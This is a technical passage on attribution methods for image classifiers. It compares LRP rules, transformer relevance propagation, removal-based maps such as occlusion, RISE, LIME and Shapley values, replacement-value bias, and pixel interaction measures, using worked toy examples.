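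Using different rules in different layers is a compromise between these two faults. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which uses LRP to look for faulty decision strategies, applies the epsilon rule near the output, the gamma rule in the middle and a special rule for bounded pixel values near the input. Another mixture, from 2020, uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers at the top and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* notes that this mixture's proponents suggested it as best practice. A variant adds a flat rule in the lowest layers, where each neuron's relevance is divided equally among its inputs. This makes the map smoother but loses detail about individual pixels.

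### The Taylor justification and its critics

The main theoretical argument for these rules uses Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by its value there plus each input's slope times its distance from that point. If the function is 0 at the chosen point, called a root point, only the products remain, and they divide the output among the inputs:

f(x) ≈ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃), where f(x̃) = 0

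Bach and colleagues considered expanding the whole network in this way, but suitable root points are hard to find. A root very close to the image may look identical to it, so a person learns little from the differences between them. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) replaced the single large expansion with a simple one for each neuron. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes how different root points in these expansions yield different LRP rules. For example, a root at zero gives the basic rule.

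In the AND network, the map depends heavily on the choice of root point. The score is 0 everywhere on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, and its slopes on the bright side of that line are both 1. For the image (1, 1), the root (0.5, 0.5) gives the map (0.5, 0.5), the root (0.2, 0.8) gives (0.8, 0.2), and the root (1, 0) gives (0, 1). Each map adds up to the score. Choosing among them takes an additional requirement, such as using the root nearest the image, which would select the first map.

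Sixt and Landgraf prove that the problem is worse in deep networks. If the root points don't change when a layer's input changes slightly, the method reduces to a form of gradient times input. If they do change, the user can justify any map, because each layer's expansion uses the slope of the relevance computed in the layer above, and that slope then depends on how the user chose to move the root point.

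Sixt and Landgraf also point out that a root point must lie in the same linear region as the input, which is the set of inputs around it where the slopes stay constant. The basic rule breaks this condition in AND, because the ReLU is on at (1, 1) and off at (0, 0). In a small trained network, they found that many root points fell outside the correct region.

Defenders of LRP accept that the rules involve choices. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* argues that no single rule suits all models equally well, because networks differ in their nonlinear units and input ranges. On this view, experiments should decide which rules to use. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tested single rules and mixtures on artificial scenes where the researchers knew which objects mattered. Sixt and Landgraf report that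 CLEVR-XAI's developers claimed their maps avoided the insensitivity described above, but they dispute this after their own reproduction study.

The defence is reasonable for an engineer who has tested a particular mixture on the network in question. But anyone who relies on it can no longer claim that theory makes the map reliable, so a developer who offers an LRP map as evidence needs to supply the tests too.

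### What vision transformers break

The rules above suit networks made of weighted sums and ReLUs. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers. Many models add a class token that gathers information from the patches and produces the class scores. The tokens exchange information through attention, which computes

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), O = A · V

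Q, K and V are three different linear transformations of the tokens, and d is the length of the lists in Q and K. The softmax turns each row into positive weights that sum to 1. Each output token in O is therefore a weighted average of the values in V.

The product A · V breaks conservation because both factors depend on the image. Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 2 to give 1. Multiplying each factor by the product's slope with respect to that factor assigns 1 to each, so a relevance of 1 becomes 2. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) prove in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that this propagation doesn't conserve relevance in general.

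Layer normalisation has the opposite effect and makes almost all the relevance vanish when each input's share is calculated as the input times its slope. The layer subtracts the mean from a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling every number leaves the result practically unchanged. If scaling all inputs together has no effect, the inputs times their slopes must sum to 0. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and layer normalisation as the main reasons for unreliable maps.

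Skip connections add a layer's input to its output. Passing relevance back through this addition conserves the total but can make the individual relevances very large. If the two parts are 1,000 and −999, their sum is 1, and the basic rule gives them 1,000 and −999 times the sum's relevance.

### How later rules repair the damage

Chefer and colleagues rescale the relevance at every matrix product and skip connection so that the two parts each stay between 0 and the incoming total. In the last example, both parts receive about 0.5. This keeps the values from becoming huge, but it gives positive relevance to the part that lowered the sum. The method then multiplies the relevance of each attention weight by its gradient, keeps only the positive results and combines them across layers. The final map has one value per patch and is enlarged to the size of the image.

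*XAI for Transformers* treats the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants. Attention then becomes a weighted sum, and all relevance passes through the values. This approach, later called CP-LRP, conserves relevance but ignores how the image determined the attention weights. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that DAVE, a newer method, also holds the attention weights fixed.

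Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, send relevance through the attention weights too. They split the relevance of each product equally between its two factors, so the weight of 0.5 and the value of 2 would each receive half. For the softmax they use a Taylor expansion at the actual input:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · (Rᵢ′ − sᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ′)

Here xᵢ is an input to the softmax, sᵢ is the matching output, and R′ is the relevance passed back from the layer above. A softmax over N inputs outputs 1/N for each even when all the inputs are 0, so Achtibat and colleagues let a hidden bias absorb part of the relevance. For normalisation, they treat the standard deviation as constant, as CP-LRP does.

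Their 2024 experiment on the transformer ViT-B-16 removed patches in order of relevance. It scored each method by the gap between removing the least and the most relevant patches first, so a higher score is better:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 |
| CP-LRP with the epsilon rule | 2.53 |
| CP-LRP with the gamma rule | 6.06 |
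| AttnLRP with the gamma rule | 6.19 |

AttnLRP scored highest, but nearly all of its lead over the original CP-LRP came from using the gamma rule in linear layers. Its new treatment of attention added only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting γ remains crucial for vision transformers.

In 2025, *Revisiting LRP* found that earlier rules also violate conservation by ignoring the relevance belonging to the information transformers receive about each token's position.

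### Why an attention map is not a relevance map

Attention weights don't measure how much each patch contributes to a class score, although people often present them as a heat map because they are easy to extract and look like one. A weight determines how much of a patch's value enters the average, but the effect on the score also depends on what that value contains. Suppose two patches have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and their values would add 0 and 10 to the dog score at full weight. They actually contribute 0 and 1, so the attention map highlights the patch that adds nothing. For a cat score the contributions could be reversed, but the attention map would stay the same.

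Attention rollout, the method in the table, multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to follow information back to the patches. Chefer and colleagues point out that its result is the same for every class and doesn't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Achtibat and colleagues add that attention maps leave out the other parts of the network, such as the feed-forward layers.

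More recent work shows that attention can still be a useful ingredient. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, kept only the unusually large values in each head's rollout map. On photographs of Mexican buildings, the filtered maps agreed better than AttnLRP with where people looked, scoring 0.77 against 0.62 on one measure, but this is evidence only that the maps are plausible. When the highlighted patches were removed, the filtered maps did slightly worse than AttnLRP, scoring 0.323 against 0.315, where lower is better. A second version beat AttnLRP on this test with a score of 0.282, but it multiplies attention by class gradients, so it is no longer a raw attention map.

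*What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) combines attention, values and gradients, and keeps negative scores. For a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, its map for "tusker" marks the elephant as evidence for the class and the zebra as evidence against it. The map for "zebra" does the reverse. In a patch-removal test on ImageNet photographs, the method scored 0.382, compared with 0.340 for the LRP-based method of Chefer and colleagues and 0.269 for attention rollout, and it was 8.4 times faster than the LRP-based method. These results weaken the case for full relevance propagation when a user needs only a map of patches. However, the method doesn't divide up the class score, which remains LRP's distinctive aim.

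### When conservation fails unnoticed

Many newer vision transformers merge patches between stages or restrict attention to small windows. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, tested what happens when users apply AttnLRP to such networks without rules for the added operations. They measured the sum of the pixel relevances divided by the class score, which should be 1, and how often the map's brightest point fell on the object:

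| Network | AttnLRP: sum | AttnLRP: on object | HiLRP: sum | HiLRP: on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 98% | 0.77 | 96% |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.00 | 80% | 0.38 | 98% |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 84% | 0.13 | 96% |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 93% | 0.35 | 97% |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 89% | 0.16 | 96% |

The AttnLRP maps look convincing because a map that sums to zero still has a brightest point. A reader would notice the failure only by adding up the relevance values. One cause is a normalisation layer that the program has missed, so HiLRP stops with an error if it finds such a layer. It also records the total relevance at each stage, an easy check that any developer could include with a map.

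HiLRP builds its rules from four kinds of operation: linear maps, products of two variable factors, normalisations and rearrangements. Nishankar and colleagues prove conservation for these operations, but their pixel sums fall short, ranging from 0.13 to 0.77, which they attribute to the gamma rule in the first layers. The location results are also less impressive than they look, because the test photographs mostly show large, centred objects. On two other measures of location, a fixed blob in the middle of the picture beat every method.

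The comparison also shows a trade-off between conserving relevance and locating objects. In one test, AttnLRP's softmax rule retained 29% of the relevance, while CP-LRP, which holds the attention weights fixed, retained 82%. But the softmax rule located objects better on ViT-B, a standard transformer. HiLRP holds the weights fixed despite the lower location score.

The choice of γ is a problem here too. On EfficientViT-B2, the total relevance grows sharply as γ approaches 0. On every network tested, γ affects where the bright areas fall. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't determine its value. A developer who submits such a map should therefore state the rule and settings for each type of layer, and show how the map changes with γ.

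## Computing a map by removing pixels

The most direct way to find out whether a pixel matters is to remove it and run the network again. Methods that do this need no gradients and no rules for individual layers, so an assessor can use them on a network whose weights the developer keeps secret. However, they take hundreds or thousands of network runs per map, far more than a plain gradient map takes.

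*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 such methods by three choices: how to remove pixels, which output to measure, and how to summarise the results as one number per pixel. Sliding patches, RISE and LIME differ mainly in how they summarise the results. The first examples below all replace removed pixels with black so that their summaries can be compared.

### Sliding a patch across the image

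In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered part of a photograph with a grey square and recorded the probability of the correct class. They then moved the square and repeated the measurement until they had covered the whole image. This method is called occlusion, and a patch's relevance is the drop it causes:

R(patch) = S(x) − S(x with the patch replaced)

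When the square hid a Pomeranian's face but not the ball in the same picture, the network's top prediction changed to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to the lettering, but covering the wheel hurt the classification more. A strong response inside the network therefore doesn't show that the output depends on it.

The method runs the network once per position, plus once for the intact image. A 64-by-64-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time has 441 positions in a 224-by-224-pixel image. Removing every pixel separately would take 50,176 runs.

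With a one-pixel patch and a black replacement, occlusion is the same as the dead-pixel test for the two obstacle detectors, so the maps for the input (1, 1) are (1, 1) for AND and (0, 0) for OR. OR's blank map is misleading in one respect, because blacking out both pixels would reduce its score to 0. Occluding one pixel at a time misses this because either pixel alone keeps the score at 1. A patch that covers both pixels reveals it, but lowers both networks' scores by 1, so it can't distinguish AND from OR.

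### Averaging over random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, remove many parts of the image at once, in random combinations. For each run, the program fills a grid of 7 by 7 cells with zeros and ones at equal odds. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image with soft edges, shifts it by a random number of pixels and multiplies the image by it. A pixel's relevance is its average score over the N masked images, weighted by how much of the pixel each mask kept:

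Rᵢ = (1 / (N · E[M])) · Σₖ S(x · Mₖ) · Mₖ(i)

Here Mₖ(i) is the value of mask k at pixel i, and E[M] is the average mask value, 0.5. Petsiuk and colleagues used class probabilities as scores, with 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, another photograph classifier. When ResNet-50 identified a cow in a picture of sheep, one of their maps showed that it had misclassified a black sheep as a cow. They report that some maps are noisy, especially when objects vary in size, because the masks are only a sample.

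When each pixel is its own cell, RISE gives the small AND network the map (0.5, 0.5) and the small OR network the map (1, 1). If a mask keeps pixel 1, AND scores 1 only if the mask also keeps pixel 2, which happens half the time, while OR always scores 1. RISE therefore gives OR the larger values, whereas occlusion gives them to AND.

These values all include the same constant, whatever the pixel contributes. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) shows that for linear classifiers, a pixel's RISE value is the bias plus half the sum of all pixels' contributions plus half its own contribution. In Batra's dog score, pixel 4 contributes nothing but has a RISE value of 220.6, and pixel 2 contributes 300.3 and has a value of 370.7. Readers can therefore compare pixels within a RISE map, but the values aren't shares of the score.

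### Fitting a linear model over superpixels

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, approximates the network near one image with a linear model. A program first divides the image into superpixels. It then makes copies with random sets of superpixels greyed out, runs the network on each copy, and finds the weights w that minimise

Σₖ πₖ · (S(xₖ) − w₀ − Σⱼ wⱼzₖⱼ)², with πₖ = exp(−D(x, xₖ)² / σ²)

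In this formula, zₖⱼ is 1 if copy k keeps superpixel j and 0 otherwise, and D is the distance between the copy and the original. Copies closer to the original count more, and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance. The weight wⱼ becomes the relevance of every pixel in superpixel j. LIME also limits the number of superpixels in the explanation or penalises large weights. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives the common default as 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies.

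For the two small networks, suppose that each pixel is a superpixel and that σ gives an image with one black pixel a weight of 0.5. An image with two black pixels then has a weight of 0.25. Without a penalty, the fit gives (0.67, 0.67) for AND and (0.33, 0.33) for OR. If an image with one black pixel has weight a, each pixel receives 1/(1 + a) in AND and a/(1 + a) in OR. As a approaches 0, the maps approach those of occlusion, and as a approaches 1, both approach (0.5, 0.5). How clearly LIME separates the two detectors therefore depends on σ, which most readers of the map will never see.

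Checking how well the linear model fits the network can reveal a problem. At (1, 1), the linear models predict 0.89 for AND and 1.11 for OR, although both networks score 1. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend estimating how well the linear model matches the network on the copies and reporting the result with the explanation.

Superpixels limit what LIME can find. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) notes that LIME can't locate evidence within a superpixel, because its regression uses the on-off variables rather than the image itself. *LIMEcraft* (2021) found the usual superpixels unacceptable for noisy images and partly hidden objects, and lets users draw their own. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no set of superpixels can explain why a classifier calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone isn't located in any particular part of the image.

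### Averaging over every order of removal

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For an image, the program removes pixels one at a time until none are left and records how much each removal lowers the score. It repeats this for every possible order and averages each pixel's drops. With d pixels, the formula is

Rᵢ = Σ_K [k! · (d − k − 1)! / d!] · (v(K ∪ {i}) − v(K))

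The sum runs over every set K of other pixels, k is the number of pixels in K, and v(K) is the score when the image keeps only those pixels.

In the AND network, the first removal lowers the output by 1 and the second doesn't change it. In the OR network, only the second removal lowers the output, also by 1. Each pixel comes first in one of the two orders, so averaging over the orders gives both networks the map (0.5, 0.5), as Integrated Gradients did from a black baseline.

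*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) calls its version SHAP and justifies it with a uniqueness theorem. Among methods that explain a score as a sum of effects, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The effects must add up to the score, and missing features must receive an effect of zero. The third condition, consistency, is that a feature that contributes at least as much in model B as in model A, whatever other features are present, must not receive a lower effect in B.

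The theorem doesn't make Shapley values the best choice for every question. Occlusion measures only the effect of removing a pixel from the intact image, which is what an assessor needs to know about a single dead pixel. But it gives the two pixels in the OR example no credit, even though either could supply the evidence alone. Shapley values credit both pixels, but they average the effects of removing a pixel first and last, so they can't distinguish needing both pixels from needing either one. An assessor can still see this difference by comparing the separate drops for the first and last removals, and interaction indices built on Shapley values measure it systematically.

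### What exact Shapley values cost

Computing exact Shapley values for d pixels means scoring every subset of them, which takes 2ᵈ runs of the network. Even with only 50 superpixels, there are about 1.1 quadrillion subsets, and scoring them all at 1,000 images per second would take about 36,000 years.

One shortcut is to estimate the map from a sample of the orders. With 50 superpixels, 100 orders take 4,902 runs, which is 49 for each order plus two for the intact and empty images that all orders share. For AND or OR, a single order gives (1, 0) or (0, 1), and with 100 orders the standard error is still 0.05 per pixel. Summing the map's values can't reveal this error, because the drops in every order add up to the right total.

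Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's shortcut, fits a linear model as LIME does but chooses the weights so that the full calculation returns exact Shapley values. In tests on decision trees, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that regression gave much more accurate estimates than averaging over sampled orders. Kernel SHAP gives the most weight to images that are almost intact or almost blank, so its maps depend heavily on the network's output for the almost blank ones.

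Superpixels reduce d but discard information. If the two pixels belonged to one superpixel, it would receive the whole score of 1 for both AND and OR.

| Method | AND at (1, 1) | OR at (1, 1) | Runs for one photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one pixel at a time | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 50,177 |
| Occlusion, one patch over both pixels | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 442 with a 64-pixel square |
| RISE | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | 4,000 to 8,000 |
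| LIME, a = 0.5 | (0.67, 0.67) | (0.33, 0.33) | 1,000 |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 4,902 with 50 superpixels and 100 orders |

Faster hardware has shortened these computations. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues took about 10 minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception network. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) computed a LIME map for a later Inception network in 4.4 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

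### What a black patch does to the scores

A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so these methods replace pixels instead of removing them. The replacement values can themselves change the score.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and classified the images with ResNet-50. As more patches went black, the network increasingly classified the images as "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", whatever the photograph showed. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the network's new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones. A drop in score therefore reflects both the loss of evidence and the effect of the black squares themselves.

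This affects LIME badly because it usually greys out each superpixel with probability one half. With 50 superpixels, nearly every copy is missing between 15 and 35 of them. Jain and colleagues computed LIME maps with eight replacement colours and compared the top superpixels. For ResNet-50, maps made with different colours agreed barely more than random maps did.

Jain and colleagues found two remedies. A vision transformer accepts any number of patches, so the program can drop a patch's token instead of painting over it. The small transformer they tested then mostly kept its original answer or gave a related one. Retraining ResNet-50 with half the patches missing reduced the bias. However, the maps then describe the retrained network, so they help an assessor only if the developer deploys that version.

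*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) proposes a correction that needs less computation and leaves the network unchanged. It replaces the class scores z with Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b is a constant. The method fits W and b so that the corrected scores for masked images favour the class the network chose for the intact image. This may also hide real drops in that class's score, because some masks remove the evidence the class depended on.

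### Blur, noise and other simple replacements

Blurring avoids the sharp edges that can create false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background for a balloon. But they found that blurring a small region removes too little, because a good classifier can often infer the missing detail from the surroundings.

Using noise instead of black can change what the map measures. In a linear classifier, blacking out a pixel subtracts its weight times its value from the score. Picard and colleagues show that adding random noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel changes the score by half the pixel's weight on average, whatever its value. A map made this way measures sensitivity rather than attribution.

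Picard and colleagues compared eleven simple replacements for removed pixels, including single colours, noise and shuffled pixels. They measured how far each one lowered the class scores and how far it moved the image from the nearest training image, as represented inside the network. Replacements that lowered the scores more also moved the image farther from the training images. When the whole image consisted of the replacement, the network still assigned a class with high confidence for most of the replacements they checked. They achieved a better compromise between the two measures by computing, for each network, a replacement image that brings the activity just before the output layer close to zero.

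### Filling the gap with a generative model

A generative model can replace the removed pixels with plausible content, a technique called inpainting. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) favours it because masks and blurs produce images unlike natural ones. Lindl and colleagues tried eight replacement colours in LIME on a photograph of a band-aid, and none of the resulting maps ranked the band-aid first, but the map made with an inpainting model called LaMa did.

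Some inpainting models produce unrealistic images. Lindl and colleagues measured how much the features a network extracts from the altered images differed from those of real photographs, so a lower score means more realistic images. LaMa scored 6.7 and plain colours 30.5, but an older inpainting model, DeepFill, scored 56.5. Maps took about 12 seconds to make with LaMa and 4.4 with plain colours, and the LaMa maps varied slightly more between repeated runs. On a test of how well the highlighted region could be classified by itself, where lower is better, LaMa's best average was −1.82 against −1.63 for plain colours, a small gain compared with the variation between images.

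The main danger is that a good inpainting model restores the masked evidence. When Lindl and colleagues masked three rose hips, LaMa redrew them from slivers left at the edges, and the classifier remained confident. Widening the mask by 8 pixels removed the rose hips. Picard and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. The inpainting model replaces missing snow with more snow, and may even paint snow over the dog, so removing the real evidence barely affects the score.

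The same thing can happen in AND. Suppose that the two pixels always match in the training images, half of which are white and half black. These are the occlusion maps at (1, 1), removing one pixel at a time:

| Replacement for the removed pixel | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Black | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| The same pixel from a random training image | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| The average of both pixels, as in a blur | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
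| The most realistic value, given the other pixel | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The most realistic replacement always restores the white pixel, so it makes AND look as robust as OR. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between drawing replacements independently of the remaining features and drawing them to fit those features. The two approaches give the same result only if the features are independent, and neighbouring pixels in photographs are not independent.

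One check is to repeat the calculation with a different inpainting model. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) did this when it removed objects from scenes to compare people's descriptions with those of AI models. It used two inpainting models because such a model fills the masked area with what it predicts is likely and may alter things outside the mask. The paper's main finding held with both. Agreement between models is weaker evidence in the husky case, since any competent inpainting model would probably add snow.

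The right replacement also depends on the question. A dead camera pixel reads black, so black is the correct choice for testing that failure, even if no training image contained a dead pixel. Inpainting instead tests how the network would respond if the scene lacked an object. A developer who used it to test for dead pixels would wrongly conclude that AND can safely lose a pixel.

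## Measuring how pixels act together

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values each produce the map (0.5, 0.5) for both AND and OR, because a map has only one number per pixel and cannot record the joint effect of two pixels. An assessor who measures that effect separately can tell the two obstacle detectors apart by running each network four times. A photograph contains more than a billion pairs of pixels, so methods for real images also have to choose which pairs to examine.

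### What one number per pixel does with a joint effect

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, prove that fourteen common methods all compute a pixel's relevance as a weighted sum of main effects and interaction effects, and differ only in the weights. A main effect is what a pixel produces by itself. An interaction effect is what a group of pixels produces jointly, beyond the effects of the smaller groups within it.

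Their example is a network whose score for "study room" is 3 · book + 2 · desk · lamp · book, where each object counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. With all three present, the score is 5. The book has a main effect of 3, and the three objects have an interaction effect of 2. Different methods divide the score as follows:

| Method | Book | Desk | Lamp | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
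| Shapley values | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 5 |
| Occlusion, one object at a time | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Slopes in the empty room | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Shapley values split the interaction effect equally among the three objects. Occlusion counts the effect three times, because removing any one object eliminates it, so each object gets credit for all of it. Slopes measured in the empty room capture none of it.

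Gradient times input measures slopes at the image, where the other objects are present and have already changed those slopes. It can therefore include interaction effects, although Deng and colleagues also class it as a method that drops them, since it treats the network as if it were linear. In the full study room the slopes are 5, 2 and 2, so gradient times input overcounts the interaction, as occlusion does. In OR at (1, 1) the slopes are 0, so it loses the main effects as well as the interaction.

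Integrated Gradients also splits interaction effects between pixels, but not always equally. For the function x₁² · x₂ at (1, 1) with a black baseline, it assigns two thirds of the output to pixel 1 and one third to pixel 2, while Shapley values assign half to each. Occlusion with large patches can even credit a pixel with an interaction it isn't part of, because the patch also covers a pixel that is.

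Deng and colleagues argue that an attribution method should assign a pixel's main effect entirely to that pixel, and an interaction effect entirely to the pixels that produce it. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. But a reader still can't tell from a relevance of 0.5 whether it reflects the pixel's main effect or its share of an interaction effect.

### The Harsanyi dividend

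In *How does this interaction affect me?*, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) define a group of features as interacting if the function cannot be written as a sum of parts that each leave out at least one member of the group. Two pixels interact, for example, if the score cannot be written as a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂. Batra's linear classifier has no interactions, because its score is a sum of products that each contain only one pixel.

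The Harsanyi dividend, a measure from game theory, gives the interaction a size and a sign. Let v(T) be the score when the pixels in the set T keep their values and all others take their baseline values. The dividend of a group K is

H(K) = Σ_T (−1)^(|K| − |T|) · v(T)

where the sum runs over every subset T of K, including the empty one, and |K| is the number of pixels in K. For two pixels, the formula becomes

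H(1, 2) = v(1, 2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none)

With a black baseline and the image (1, 1), the two networks give:

| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of pixel 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Main effect of pixel 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Interaction effect | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 |

The interaction is +1 in AND because the output is 1 only when both pixels are white, and −1 in OR because either white pixel is enough. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) equivalently computes it as a pixel's effect when the other is present minus its effect when the other is absent. In AND, pixel 2 adds 1 if pixel 1 is white and 0 if it is black. In OR, it adds 0 if pixel 1 is white and 1 if it is black.

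The main effects and dividends of all groups add up to the image's score minus the baseline's score, as *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) notes. They also explain why AND and OR have identical Shapley maps. Each pixel receives its main effect plus half the interaction, which is 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in AND and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in OR.

Two pixels can have a negative dividend without being substitutes. For example, pixel 1 might raise the score to 1 unless pixel 2 is white, in which case the score stays at 0. The dividend is again −1, but the main effects are now 1 and 0, because pixel 2 blocks pixel 1. Partial substitutes can also interact positively when they are evidence against a class. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) found this with negative adjectives in a film review, where each extra adjective lowered the score by less.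 An assessor therefore needs the main effects as well as the interaction.

### How the choice of an absent pixel changes the sign

Every dividend depends on v(T), and so on what the program puts in place of an absent pixel. Sarpong and Commey call the value function often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution, and interactions inherit the problem. Suppose again that the two pixels always match in the training images, half of which are white and half black. The interaction effects at (1, 1) are then:

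| Value of an absent pixel | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +1 | −1 |
| Mid-grey, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| From a random training image, ignoring the pixels kept | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| From a random training image that matches the pixels kept | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With a grey baseline, neither network's ReLU switches on or off between the baseline and the image, so both networks behave like linear ones and the interaction disappears. If the replacement has to match the pixels that were kept, as with inpainting, it restores the missing white pixel and makes AND's interaction negative. The +1 and −1 hold only for pixels that turn black when they fail, so a developer who reports an interaction should also state the replacement used.

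### Second derivatives

Researchers can also look for interactions without removing any pixels. The Hessian of a class score is a table of second derivatives, with one entry for each pair of pixels:

Hᵢⱼ = ∂²S/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

The Hessian's (i, j) entry is the rate at which pixel i's slope changes as pixel j changes. It is 0 if the pixels don't interact, but in a ReLU network it is also 0 almost everywhere even if they do, because the score is made of linear pieces that meet at kinks. At (1, 1), for example, AND's slopes are (1, 1), and they stay the same after any small change to the image. The interaction comes entirely from the kink, where the second derivative doesn't exist.

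Janizek and colleagues replace every ReLU with a smooth approximation called SoftPlus, which needs no retraining:

SoftPlus(z) = (1/b) · log(1 + e^(bz))

The smoothed function follows the ReLU more closely as b increases. With b = 10, the Hessian entry at (1, 1) is +0.00045 for AND and −0.00045 for OR. The signs are right, but the entries are tiny because the image is far from the kink. With b = 1, the entries grow to +0.20 and −0.20, but the smoothed networks are no longer much like the originals. The Harsanyi dividend of the smoothed AND is 0.24, compared with 0.86 for b = 10 and 1 for the original network.

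Integrated Hessians, the method that Janizek and colleagues propose, collects second derivatives along the path from the baseline instead of only at the image. The Integrated Gradients value of pixel i is itself a function of the image, so the method applies Integrated Gradients to it a second time and asks how much pixel j contributed:

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²S(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

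This formula applies to pairs of different pixels. A pixel's main effect is its Integrated Gradients value minus its interactions with all other pixels, so the whole table adds up to the difference in score.

With a black baseline and very slight smoothing, Γ₁₂ is +0.17 for AND and −0.17 for OR, so the method distinguishes the two networks. Each pair appears twice in the table, as (1, 2) and (2, 1), so the interactions total +0.35 and −0.35, well short of the dividends of +1 and −1. The main effects are 0.33 per pixel for AND and 0.67 for OR. AND has nonzero main effects, even though neither pixel can raise the score by itself, because the path brightens both pixels together and the method assigns part of the resulting curvature in the score to each pixel individually. A "main effect" from Integrated Hessians is therefore not the effect of a pixel alone.

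The integration matters most where a network has saturated. Janizek and colleagues give the example of a network that scores 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. When neither input is on or both are, Integrated Gradients attributes 0 to each input, and the Hessian at the input is also 0. But Integrated Hessians finds a negative interaction only when both are on.

The main test of Integrated Hessians used simulated data with ten features, where the correct answer was a sum of twenty pairwise interactions. In the plotted comparison, Integrated Hessians identified the most important pairs faster than every other method except an estimate of the Shapley interaction index, which took far more computation. With 500 features, that estimate would have needed about 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs. This is good evidence that Integrated Hessians finds pairwise interactions in small networks, but a typical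 photograph has a hundred times as many pixels as the 500 features considered here.

### Three pixels and the indices that summarise them

With more than two pixels, the interaction of a pair can depend on which other pixels are present. For a set T of other pixels, the pair's interaction is

δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T and i, j) − v(T and i) − v(T and j) + v(T)

The Harsanyi dividend of a pair uses only the empty set. Several indices instead average over all sets T, but they do so differently. With n pixels in all and t pixels in T, the Shapley interaction index is

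Σ_T [t! · (n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)!] · δᵢⱼ(T)

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, object that these values don't add up to the score when combined with the Shapley values of single pixels. Their own index gives each single pixel its main effect, v(i) − v(none), and each pair

(2/n) · Σ_T δᵢⱼ(T) / C(n − 1, t)

where C(n − 1, t) is the number of ways to choose t items from n − 1. The main effects and pairs now add up to the full difference in score, because the pairs absorb the effects of all larger groups.

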